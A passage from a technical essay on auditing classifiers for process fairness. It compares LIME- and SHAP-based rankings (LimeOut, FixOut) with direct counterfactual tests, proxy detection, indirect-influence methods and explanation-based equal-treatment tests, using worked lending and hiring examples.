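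$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(a_i, x_i) \neq \hat{y}(a_i', x_i)\big].$$

The auditor should also record the change in probability, which a count of decisions does not show. For an attribute with several values, such as race, she tries each of the other values.

This test is a better way than a ranking to tell whether a classifier depends on an attribute, because it applies the definition of dependence. It uses no kernel, binning or linear model that could distort the result, and it doesn't require choosing k. All the decisions would change for the lender that matches sex with region, and about 99 percent would change for the version with ten other features.

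The result also estimates the share of decisions that depend on sex, which a rank of sixth or eleventh does not. If 12 of 500 decisions change, the auditor can report that sex decides about 2.4 percent of cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 4.2 percent. If none change, she can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below 0.6 percent.

The test can also find effects on small groups, such as the penalty for self-employed women that LIME's coefficients did not show. A sample of 500 applicants would include about 25 self-employed people, and changing their recorded sex would change each person's predicted probability by 0.40.

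Testing 500 people on an attribute with two values also takes only 1,000 queries, compared with 2.5 million for 500 LIME explanations at the default sample size.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compared the two approaches in software that screens job applicants. Its system flags a decision by changing the protected features and observing the effect. The size of those features' contributions alone failed to identify the decisions that had changed. The paper is promoting its own system, but the finding agrees with the worked examples. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of hate speech detection, likewise uses measured unfairness to individuals as the ground truth for scoring explanations.

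The direct test can miss dependence for a particular person. If a model refuses anyone who is a woman or has an employment gap, changing the sex of a woman with a gap has no effect, because the gap is enough for a refusal. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues found that an explainer that removed one word at a time did poorly on decision trees, where removing one word often changed nothing. People without employment gaps would reveal the dependence, so the audit sample needs to include enough of them.

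Some kinds of explanation can make a direct search take even less work. Yadav and colleagues consider counterfactual explanations, which give the closest record that would get a different decision. For a linear classifier, the difference between the original record and this one is proportional to the classifier's weights, so an auditor can tell from one explanation whether the classifier uses sex. But this works only if the classifier is linear and its owner supplies honest explanations.

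### What a ranking adds

A ranking compares sex with every other feature. An auditor who learns that sex determines the outcome in 2 percent of cases may want to know whether income does so in 3 percent or 60 percent. She could get a similar comparison by changing each feature in turn, but she would have to decide how large a change in income is comparable to a change of sex. LIME's bins also reflect such a choice.

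A ranking can also reveal a problem that nobody would test for directly because nobody suspects it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained an image classifier on 20 photographs, selected so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number of students who mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

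This advantage matters most for images and text, which can have thousands of possible features. A lender's model may have only 14 or 20, so an auditor could test them all. LimeOut also loses most of the advantage because its count rule needs a list of sensitive attributes before the audit starts, and the auditor can directly test any attribute on that list, such as sex.

An auditor can also combine LIME with tests that change a feature's value, as FairLay-ML does. It changes the sensitive attribute to test for discrimination and uses LIME to explain individual decisions that the user selects. If LIME ranks an unexpected feature highly, the auditor can then change that feature alone and see how many decisions depend on it.

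Rankings can also miss a dependence that the classifier's owner wants to hide. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that a model can be built so that its explanations do not reveal its dependence on a sensitive attribute.

### Unrealistic records in both methods

The direct test can also create people who could not exist. Suppose a census classifier ignores sex except that it gives a female "husband" a probability 0.50 lower than a male one. With a wide kernel, LIME would give every man a coefficient of about 0.20 for sex, because about 40 percent of the altered records are husbands. The direct test would find a drop of 0.50 for every husband. Both results correctly show that the classifier depends on sex, but this dependence affects no real person.

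The problem is easier to control in the direct test, which changes only one feature of a real record. LIME redraws every feature, so it can combine values that never occur together, even among features unrelated to sex. The direct test also lets the auditor see which pairs include an impossible record and report them separately. If predictions change for husbands but not for unmarried people, she has reason to suspect an artifact.

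She might instead change "husband" to "wife" whenever she changes a man's sex, which would make the altered record realistic. But then two features have changed, and either one could have caused a different prediction. The underlying difficulty, as Popoola and Sheppard point out, is that other features may depend on the attribute the auditor changes, as in the example of the red cars.

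## Correlated features and proxies

A classifier that receives no sensitive attributes always passes LimeOut's audit, regardless of k and the count rule, because the ranking can contain only the classifier's inputs. For example, the lender Birch would pass even though it uses employment gaps, a proxy for sex. The direct test would also miss this, because there is no recorded sex to change.

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, give redlining as the classic case of a proxy. The decision process excluded race but used zip codes, which are strongly linked to race where housing is segregated. The zip codes are a "redundant encoding" of race, a term that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) takes from Barocas and Selbst. Such an encoding can also be spread over many features, such as those in a person's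 browsing history, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025).

LimeOut can produce such a model. Bhargava and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult data without sex, race or marital status. It would pass the audit automatically, although it still receives "relationship" as an input. It was almost as accurate as the original, perhaps because the three attributes were of little use or because the remaining inputs encode most of what those attributes contributed.

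### How correlated features share importance

Suppose a lender's records include each applicant's sex and title, "Mr." or "Ms.", and the two disagree for 1 percent of applicants because of clerical errors. Let $s = 1$ for a man and $t = 1$ for "Mr.", and let the approval probability be

$$f = 0.40 + 0.20\,[\theta s + (1-\theta)\,t].$$

The model uses only sex when $\theta = 1$ and only the title when $\theta = 0$. Both versions give 99 percent of applicants the same probability, and they are equally accurate if repayment among the other 1 percent fits neither version better. But LIME's coefficient for sex has magnitude 0.20 in the first version and 0 in the second, so sex ranks first in one and last in the other.

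Both rankings are correct, because changing only the recorded sex would alter every applicant's probability in the first model and nobody's in the second. But this difference in dependence hardly affects how the lender treats anyone.

Intermediate values of $\theta$ split the importance between the two features. Suppose the model also has ten other features with coefficients of 0.06 each. At $\theta = 0.25$, the coefficients are 0.15 for the title and 0.05 for sex, so sex ranks last of the twelve features and the model passes at k = 10. If the same model had no title feature, sex would have a coefficient of 0.20 and rank first.

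How easily training data can distinguish the two versions depends on the correlation. For two standardized features with correlation $\rho$, a model that gives all its weight $\beta$ to one feature differs from a model that gives it all to the other by a mean squared amount of

$$2\beta^2(1-\rho).$$

Here $\beta$ is 0.10 and the correlation $\rho$ is 0.98, so the difference is 0.0004. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the difference would be 25 times as large.

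The training method also affects how evenly importance is divided within a group of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) compares several methods. The lasso keeps one feature and drops the rest. A large random forest divides the importance almost equally because it trains its trees independently. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so the feature that happens to be used first gets most of the group's importance. The paper's idealized formula gives this feature $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the others, or 5.3 times at a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$. In the paper's experiments at that correlation, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

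### What happened to "relationship"

The published rankings for LimeOut and FixOut include what may be an exchange of this kind. After the averaged-model repair reduced reliance on marital status, "relationship" became more important in two classifiers trained on the Adult data:

| Feature | AdaBoost, SHAP: before | After | Random forest, LIME: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 1.15 (5th) | −2.49 (1st) | 0.22 (10th) | 0.41 (5th) |
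| Marital status | −2.57 (1st) | −0.16 (9th) | 0.74 (5th) | 0.24 (7th) |
| Sex | 0.45 (8th) | 0.25 (7th) | 1.24 (4th) | 0.31 (6th) |

The AdaBoost result from Alves and colleagues looks most like a substitution of relationship for marital status. Models trained without marital status had about 94 percent of the weight in the repaired classifier. The absolute contribution of marital status fell by 2.41 and that of relationship rose by 1.34, while no other feature in the top ten both before and after the repair changed by more than 0.22. The contribution of relationship also became negative, as that of marital status had been. The retrained models probably recovered much of the missing information from "husband", "wife" and the other relationship values.

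A sensitive attribute's contribution can grow in the same way. In the law-student classifier that Alves and colleagues ranked with SHAP, race entered the top ten only after the repair, in ninth place with a contribution of −1.94. Its contribution before the repair must have been smaller than 1.78 in magnitude, so the increase may have been small.

The random forest from Bhargava and colleagues is weaker evidence of substitution. The importance of relationship nearly doubled after the repair, but the importance of years of education rose more, from below 0.22 to 0.57, and education is not an obvious substitute for sex or marital status. In their logistic regression, relationship became less important after the repair.

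The tables show one ranking before the repair and one after, with no measure of how much the contributions vary between runs, so they do not prove that the repair caused the increases. The contributions also appear to be signed totals, so the total for the relationship feature could have increased because its positive and negative values canceled less. Even a real increase would not show that the repaired classifier treats men and women more differently.

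A better experiment would retrain the classifier many times with and without marital status, then measure how much its output changes when only "relationship" changes. It would need a control that drops an unrelated feature instead. If the effect of "relationship" grew just as much in the control, substitution for marital status could not explain the increase.

### Why an audit of one model can be a coin flip

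Caraker and colleagues prove a general result about ranking collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated with each other. They consider three properties:

- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training process might produce.
- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

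No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models from the same training process give two features opposite orders. The proof takes a few lines and has also been checked in the proof language Lean. Suppose one model gives more importance to sex and another gives more to title. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say sex. A stable ranking must then put sex first for the second model too, which is unfaithful because that model gives more importance to title.

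The coin flip requires stronger assumptions. Training must involve some randomness and treat all columns alike, and the two features must be interchangeable in the data. Then, for every model in which sex outranks title, an equally likely model has the order reversed. Exact ties have probability zero, so each order occurs half the time. Caraker and colleagues apply this to a SHAP audit of a proxy and a permitted feature that are collinear and similarly important. They conclude that an audit of one trained model flags the proxy about half the time, and that audits of two separately trained models disagree half the time.

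Correlation alone is not enough. In data from Lending Club, an online lender, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed. Caraker and colleagues give a formula for such cases. If the average gap in importance is $\Delta$ and its standard deviation across retrained models is $\sigma$, the less common order occurs with a probability of about

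$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

"Coin flip" is accurate only for features of almost equal importance. The share of models that would reverse the order of two features is 50 percent when the gap in importance is zero, but only 16 percent when the gap is one standard deviation. The theorem about audits defines "similar" loosely enough to include gaps of nearly two standard deviations, at which only about 3 percent of models would reverse the order.

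It is unclear from the experiments how close the true effects of correlated features have to be for their order to reverse. With a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differed by 0.2, the order reversed 48 percent of the time in one table and never in another.

Still, the problem does occur in credit data. In the German dataset, Caraker and colleagues found that an applicant's job category and registered telephone changed places 40 percent of the time across five retrained models. LimeOut's audit treats registered telephone as a sensitive attribute. With a looser test of all feature pairs, they classed 47 of 190 as unstable in the German data, but only 10 of 91 in Adult.

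A swap changes LimeOut's verdict only if the cutoff falls between the two features' positions. If telephone and job rank fourth and fifth, exchanging them makes no difference at k = 10. A change is more likely when the model gives nearly all the shared importance to one feature. In the example with sex and title, sex moves from first place to last, so the swap affects every cutoff between those places.

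#### Whether the result applies to LIME

Caraker and colleagues state the audit theorem for SHAP, but the argument about faithful, stable and complete rankings works for any importance score. It applies to mean absolute LIME coefficients provided that two models from the same training process rank the features in opposite orders, as the sex and title models do.

The symmetry argument behind the coin flip works for LIME, as it does for SHAP, if the two features have the same distribution and the same bins. LIME draws each feature independently from its own distribution, so exchanging the roles of two such features in a model also exchanges their expected coefficients. But sex has two values, while a proxy such as income has a range of values that LIME splits into four bins. The two are not interchangeable, so nothing guarantees a probability of one half, for LIME or for SHAP. For such pairs,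 the formula with $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ is a better guide, but the auditor would have to estimate both from LIME scores.

LIME's sampling noise would add to the variation between models. Caraker and colleagues tested one alternative to SHAP, permutation importance, on breast cancer data. It measures how much a model's performance falls when a feature's values are shuffled. With permutation importance, 91 percent of feature pairs reversed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, compared with 41 percent with SHAP. The problem is therefore not limited to SHAP, but these figures cannot be used to predict how often LIME rankings would reverse.

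### Auditing several retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, is to train many models with different random seeds and average each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over all of them. Features that the average cannot separate are reported as tied. This gives up completeness to gain stability. To keep the chance of a wrong order below 5 percent, they estimate that an auditor needs at least

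$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. They usually recommend 25. For the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, however, the formula gives about 120, and averages of 25 models still reversed the order 30 percent of the time. The reported rate fell to zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there was no second set to disagree with the first.

An outside auditor usually cannot retrain a lender's model, because she would need its training data and code. Using LIME for the calculation would also take many queries, such as 62.5 million to explain 500 predictions from each of 25 models at the default sample size.

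A more basic objection is that the deployed model, not an average of models the lender might have trained, accepts or refuses applicants. Suppose half the retrained models use only sex and half use only title. The average coefficient is 0.10 for each. If the deployed model uses only title, an audit of the average could fail the lender for a dependence on sex its model does not have. If it uses only sex, the average understates that dependence by half.

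Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. Which of two correlated features ranks higher depends on chance during training, so two auditors who examine the same deployed model should agree, apart from sampling error in their explanations. A process-fairness audit should therefore test the deployed model.

Retraining is still useful to a regulator if the lender replaces its model every month. It also shows how easily a lender could pass the audit by training 25 models and deploying one that happens to use title instead of sex. The lender's decisions would barely change.

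### Finding proxies

One way to look for proxies is to try to predict the sensitive attribute from the other inputs. Adler and colleagues did this on the Adult data with decision trees. They scored the predictions with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.62 for sex, about 0.7 for both marital status and relationship, and about 0.24 for race. Removing sex from the inputs would therefore leave a good deal of information about it in the remaining ones.

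An auditor looking for proxies should examine all the inputs together. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), which proposes a common criterion for identifying proxies among features of any type, adopts an earlier distinction between simple proxies, which are single features, and complex proxies, which are sets of features. The lender Cedar uses a complex proxy for sex, because someone who knew both an applicant's loan purpose and repayment term could guess the applicant's sex correctly 80 percent of the time. A list of features individually correlated with sex, like the one FixOut's software now produces, would miss this combination.

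To do any of this, the auditor needs data that records the sensitive attribute, even if the classifier never receives it. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) formalizes this point by counting a feature as a proxy for the protected variable only if the background knowledge mentions that variable. Black-box queries alone cannot show that Birch's employment gaps are related to sex.

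Being able to predict a sensitive attribute from other features also does not show that the classifier uses that information. Adler and colleagues describe a method by Datta and colleagues that first finds the proxies and then looks up their direct influence on the model. On the Adult dataset, it identified marital status and relationship as proxies for sex. These two features ranked first and third for influence, while sex ranked ninth.

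An auditor could adapt LimeOut in the same way by adding the proxies to the sensitive list. If she added the relationship feature, for example, the repaired logistic regression would fail the two-attribute rule. But she would need to decide how strong a proxy must be to go on the list, and that threshold is one more setting that can determine the verdict.

### Measuring indirect influence

Adler and colleagues test the classifier on data from which they have removed information about the sensitive attribute, which they call "obscuring" the attribute. They don't change the classifier, so black-box access is enough.

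To obscure sex in a numerical feature such as income, the auditor replaces each person's income with the average of men's and women's incomes at that person's percentile within their own sex. If the median income is $60,000 for men and $50,000 for women, people at either median get $55,000. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, but income no longer reveals sex. For a categorical feature, the auditor moves as few people as possible between categories until each category's share is the same for men and women. The auditor repeats this for every other input and counts how many of the classifier's predictions stay the same.

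For Birch, 60 percent of women and 20 percent of men have employment gaps, so obscuring sex brings both shares to 40 percent. This changes the recorded gap for 20 women and 20 men, and Birch's prediction reverses for all 40. Consistency, the share of unchanged predictions, falls to 0.80.

The method finds nothing for Cedar because loan purpose and repayment term are each already distributed equally between the sexes, so it leaves both columns unchanged. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that working on one feature at a time cannot guarantee that all influence is removed.

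They compared their method with a direct audit of a decision tree trained on Adult:

| Feature | Consistency, direct audit | Consistency after obscuring |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Race | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Relationship | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Marital status | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Census sampling weight | 0.99 | 0.83 |

In the direct audit, the tree showed no measurable use of sex, but obscuring sex changed 13 percent of its predictions. Some of these changes may be a side effect of altering so many columns. Obscuring the sampling weight changed 17 percent of predictions, even though the weight is a statistical adjustment that contains little information about a person and the other inputs barely predict it.

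Ranking the features by these scores would hide the result again, because sex comes thirteenth of 14 by indirect influence and race comes last, so neither would be in the top ten.

The method also cannot distinguish a feature from a perfect proxy for it. In a test with artificial data, a decision tree used only feature A, but two exact transformations of A received almost the same influence score as A. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses sex directly therefore still needs the direct test. And if men and women differ in income, the method counts the classifier's use of income as influence from sex, even if income is a good reason to approve a loan.

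#### Rebuilding the whole record

In *Disentangling Influence*, Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019) developed a successor that treats the other features together and can explain individual predictions. It trains three neural networks. An encoder compresses a person's record into a code, an adversary is trained to predict the person's sex from the code, and a decoder rebuilds the record from the code and the person's sex. The encoder's training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes codes from which the adversary can predict sex.

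The auditor can then change sex and let the decoder rebuild the rest of the record to match. She passes the rebuilt record to the classifier and uses SHAP to measure the influence of sex on the decoder and classifier combined. This resembles the counterfactual in the red-car example, where changing race also changes car color, but the decoder learns associations and cannot distinguish which are causal. In principle, this method could detect a complex proxy like Cedar's.

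On the Adult dataset, Marx and colleagues found substantially more influence from sex than a direct SHAP audit showed. But their method needs a separate encoder and decoder for each feature, so its scores do not add up to a prediction as ordinary SHAP values do.

The result also depends on how well the networks work. Marx and colleagues recommend checking how accurately the decoder rebuilds each record, how much its errors change the classifier's output, and how well the adversary can still recover the attribute. For some rare values in Adult, the code still contained information about the attribute, so the audit may have understated its influence. In a test on artificial data, a learned encoder gave an irrelevant feature false influence scores on some records, while a perfect hand-built encoder did not.

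*Fair Representation Learning using Interpolation Enabled Disentanglement* (2021) applied a related method to a classifier that predicts opioid addiction from healthcare claims. The protected attributes were age and rural residence. An audit of the disentangled features revealed the influence of two proxies that an audit of the original features did not. One of the proxies was the number of healthcare visits.

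## Dependence and unequal outcomes

The lender Ash's decisions depend on sex, yet it approves women and men at the same rate. Removing a classifier's dependence on a sensitive attribute can make its decisions less equal.

Suppose an employer tests 100 women and 100 men. In each group, 20 people have a true skill of 50, 20 have 60, and so on up to 90. The test measures men correctly but scores every woman 10 points too low. The employer wants to hire everyone with a true skill of 70 or more.

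A "blind" model receives only the test score and selects any job applicant who scores at least 70. An "adjusted" model also receives sex, adds 10 points to women's scores and uses the same cutoff.

| Model | Women hired | Men hired | Disparate impact | Decisions that change with recorded sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 40 | 60 | 0.67 | 0 of 200 |
| Adjusted | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 40 of 200 |

The adjusted model hires exactly the qualified people, but among those who scored 60, it decides by sex, hiring the 20 women and rejecting the 20 men. Sex is one of the model's two features, so the model fails LimeOut's audit under the one-attribute rule for any k of 2 or more. The blind model passes automatically, although it rejects 20 qualified women and its disparate impact is below four fifths, the minimum in the 1978 American guidelines on employee selection.

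LimeOut's repair would replace the adjusted model with one trained without sex as a feature. With a cutoff of either 60 or 70, the new model would select 20 more men than women for hiring. An American employer would still have trouble defending the adjusted model, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting employment test scores by sex.

Training can produce this kind of offset without anyone designing it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, trained models on biased data to satisfy demographic parity. The models' decision process favored the disadvantaged group, which offset the data's bias toward the other group. When the data and the decision process favored the same group, the two biases added up.

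### Outcome measures for LimeOut and FixOut

In a November 2020 study, Alves and colleagues compared LimeOut's fairness assessments and repairs with measures of outcome fairness. They were responding to Dimanov and colleagues, who had altered trained models so that they looked fair in explanations but were still unfair by other measures.

Besides disparate impact, demographic parity and equal opportunity, they measured equal accuracy, which is the difference in accuracy between groups, and predictive equality, which is the difference in false positive rates. Their printed formula for predictive equality divides false positives by all positive predictions, which gives a different quantity, so it is unclear which one they calculated.

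A month later, the first FixOut paper reported the same measures for two of the datasets, using SHAP and a weighted average for the repair.

| Dataset | LimeOut's repair | FixOut's repair |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | Demographic parity and equal opportunity improved, and disparate impact generally did; no improvement for foreign worker | Demographic parity, equal opportunity and disparate impact improved; predictive equality nearly reversed |
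| Adult | Almost no change; equal opportunity got worse for marital status with logistic regression | The same |
| Law students | Mostly no change; two measures improved for race with bagging | Not reported |
| HMDA mortgages | Mostly fair before and after | Not reported |
| Taiwanese credit cards | Mostly fair before and after | Not reported |

The results in the last two rows fit the audit's verdicts least well. LimeOut had flagged three mortgage classifiers and two credit card classifiers as unfair, yet Alves and colleagues describe both the original and repaired models as "rather fair" on most measures. They published charts rather than numbers and set no threshold for "rather fair". Their chart of disparate impact on the mortgage data is also hard to reconcile with that description, because its scale runs from −0.2 to 0.2 and a fair score would be 1.

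The comparison also covers only the 17 of 20 combinations of classifier and dataset that failed the audit, because the charts leave out the three that passed. It can therefore reveal classifiers that failed despite fair outcomes, but not those that passed despite unequal outcomes, as the blind hiring model does.

On Adult, the repair reduced the contributions of sensitive attributes but hardly changed the outcomes. Proxies such as "relationship" and real differences in income between the groups may each explain part of this. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that LimeOut cannot ensure that the fairness measures improve. In their conclusion, they nevertheless report "consistent improvements in most metrics", which fits the German data much better than the other four datasets.

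Even on the German data, the foreign-worker result may be unreliable, because only 37 of the 1,000 applicants are in the smaller group. A test set with 30 percent of the data would contain about 11 of them. If a model approved 70 percent of those 11, the approval rate would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that many apparent violations in small groups are just noise, and proposes a test that adapts to group size.

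FixOut's reversal of predictive equality is harder to dismiss because it was a general pattern across the classifiers trained on the German dataset. The group with more false positives before the repair had fewer afterward, and the gap was about the same size. Alves and colleagues also report slightly better measures for FixOut than for LimeOut, and they credit the weighted average. But FixOut used SHAP instead of LIME, which can affect which attributes the repair removes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

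### What the mismatch means for an auditor

The audit labeled five classifiers unfair despite little sign of unequal decisions. These results count against the audit if "unfair" means that one group gets worse decisions. An auditor who wants to know about outcomes should compare approval and error rates across groups instead of using the ranking.

But if process fairness is a separate requirement, we should expect a mismatch. The adjusted hiring model should fail even if its hiring rates are equal, because a man who scored 60 would have got the job if his file had listed him as a woman. Popoola and Sheppard describe a model that approves two loan applicants who are identical except for their group, but penalizes one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. They consider the model unfair even though the outcomes are the same.

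An auditor who accepts this view should report dependence and outcomes separately, and cannot use outcome measures to check the audit's result or to show that a repair worked. The LimeOut and FixOut papers, however, present improvements in outcome measures as further evidence that the repaired models are fairer.

Process fairness is a reasonable requirement in its own right, and a classifier could depend on race and still have fair outcomes. But this does not show that LimeOut's verdicts were correct, because the mortgage classifiers may not have depended on race to any important extent. The AdaBoost model for Taiwanese credit cards failed only because of a tiny contribution from sex. A classifier that barely uses sex is likely to look fair on outcome measures for sex too, so the verdict could be a false alarm whether fairness is judged by process or by outcomes. The published results cannot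 distinguish real dependence with equal outcomes from negligible dependence, but the direct test could.

### Telling groups apart by their explanations

An auditor can compare women's explanations with men's instead of looking for sex in a feature ranking. Wang, Huang and colleagues define a fair process in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) as one that applies similar logic to similar people in different groups. They pair people from one group with the most similar people from the other, explain both predictions with SHAP and test whether the two sets of explanations differ. Their score is the test's p-value, and they count values near 1 as fair. A drawback is that a p-value depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the difference.

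Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, leave out the pairing. If $\mathcal{S}(f, X)$ is the list of SHAP contributions for a person with features $X$, and $Z$ is the person's group, their condition for equal treatment is

$$\mathcal{S}(f, X) \perp Z,$$

meaning that the contributions are statistically independent of the group. The test has four steps:

1. Split the data into three parts and train the model on the first, unless it is already trained.
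2. Explain the model's predictions for the second part.
3. Train a second classifier, the "inspector", to predict each person's group from the explanations.
4. Measure how well the inspector does on the third part.

The measure is the AUC, the probability that the inspector gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other, with ties counting half. If the explanations contain no information about the group, the AUC is 0.5 for any inspector, apart from sampling error. A statistical test checks whether the observed AUC is significantly higher than 0.5.

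Equal treatment in this sense implies demographic parity. SHAP contributions add up to the prediction minus a constant, so if the full list of contributions is independent of the group, the prediction must be too. Demographic parity does not imply equal treatment, however. Suppose a model adds two features, which average 2 and −2 in one group and −2 and 2 in the other. The predictions can have the same distribution in both groups while the contributions differ sharply.

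Mougan and colleagues tested models trained on US census data, comparing pairs of racial groups. They also trained inspectors on the predictions alone, to test demographic parity. These are some of the largest contrasts, with the income task for comparison:

| Task | Groups compared | AUC from explanations | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Asian and other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
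| Employment | Other and Black | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Same address a year earlier | Asian and mixed | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.50 |

For the last three pairs, the predictions alone barely distinguished the groups, but the explanations often did. As a check, the researchers randomly assigned people to groups on the income task and got an AUC of 0.501.

#### What the inspector detects

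The inspector can reach a high AUC even when the model applies the same rules to every group. Suppose the blind hiring model's output is proportional to the test score. Women's scores tend to be lower, so their contributions are lower too, and the inspector reaches an AUC of 0.68. The model fails the audit even though it treats a man and a woman with the same score identically. It would do much better on the paired comparison, which compares people with the same or similar scores.

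Ferrara, a coauthor of the equal-treatment test, writes that an inspector beating chance proves the model treats groups differently. That is true only if "treats differently" includes applying the same rule to groups with different features. Mougan and colleagues illustrate equal treatment with blind review of conference papers from Germany and the United Kingdom. Reviewers who judged only quality would still fail the test if one country's papers were better on average.

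The test can also miss direct use of the protected attribute, because Mougan and colleagues exclude that attribute's own contribution from the inspector's input. If a model hired all the men and none of the women on the basis of sex alone, every remaining contribution would be zero and the model would pass. The proof that equal treatment implies demographic parity therefore applies to this version of the test only if the model does not receive the attribute. The inspector's AUC for the adjusted hiring model would again be 0.68, so the test could not distinguish that model from the blind one. Including the contribution of sex would raise the AUC to 1, but it would do the same for a model that added only a tenth of a point to women's scores.

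The equal-treatment test is more useful for finding proxies, because a model that never receives sex can still fail it. Birch, the lender that uses employment gaps, approves half of the women and half of the men. A flexible inspector could recognize the contributions of people with gaps and reach an AUC of 0.70. The logistic regression that Mougan and colleagues use as their main inspector would stay at 0.5, because Birch's positive and negative contributions balance out within each sex. In their tests on real income data, the AUC for one type of model ranged from 0.63 with a decision tree as the inspector to 0.82 with logistic regression. An auditor should try several inspectors before concluding that the explanations contain no information about the group.

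#### LIME compared with SHAP

Mougan and colleagues repeated their synthetic experiments with LIME in place of SHAP. A feature correlated with the protected group was relevant to the outcome in one experiment and irrelevant in the other. The two explainers gave similar AUCs in both cases, though LIME's results were less stable.

LIME was also much slower than SHAP, and the gap grew with the number of people and features. But the comparison used a version of SHAP designed for tree-based models, and an auditor with only black-box access could not use this version.

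Switching from LIME to SHAP reversed verdicts in LimeOut's rankings, but the AUCs here were similar. One likely reason is that the inspector can give each feature its own weight, so it does not matter if SHAP assigns an attribute smaller values than LIME does. But the synthetic models had only three features, whose effects were mostly additive, so the agreement might not hold for models with strong interactions.

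### Scoring features by their effect on fairness

Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, rank features by how much they affect an outcome measure. Let $h$ be a measure of bias, such as the size of the gap in approval rates. The occlusion score of feature $j$ is

$$\rho(j) = h(f_{-j}) - h(f),$$

where $f$ is a model trained on all the features and $f_{-j}$ is a model trained without feature $j$. A negative score means that bias falls when the feature is absent, so the feature makes outcomes less equal. The permutation score uses the same subtraction, but it shuffles the feature's values among people before retraining instead of deleting the feature.

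Removing sex from the adjusted hiring model would raise the gap in hiring rates from 0 to 0.20. Sex would therefore score +0.20, as a feature that makes outcomes fairer, but under LimeOut its presence in the ranking would be grounds for removing it.

In a simulation with ten features, Little and colleagues made five relevant to the outcome and correlated two of those five with the protected attribute. Both scores were strongly negative for these two features, as they should have been. On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, "husband" had the most negative score. Weekly working hours also made outcomes less equal, but removing them would reduce accuracy. On the German data, the length and size of the loan were useful for prediction without adding to the bias.

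Retraining a model for every feature takes a lot of computation, so for the real datasets the researchers instead trained 2,000 small random forests, each on a random 20 percent of the people and 20 percent of the columns. A feature's score is the average bias of the forests that did not include it, minus the average bias of all the forests. This requires no extra training for each feature.

Correlated features can hide each other's effects here too, since a model without "husband" may rely on "wife" and marital status instead. The small forests reduce this problem because most of them also lack the related columns. But each score still covers only one feature, so the scores can miss a complex proxy like Cedar's.

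The scores also describe retrained models rather than the one a lender uses. This makes them less useful to an outside auditor than to the lender's developers, who could use them to decide which features to examine. The developers would still have to judge whether a feature with a negative score is a legitimate reason for a decision, as working hours might be.
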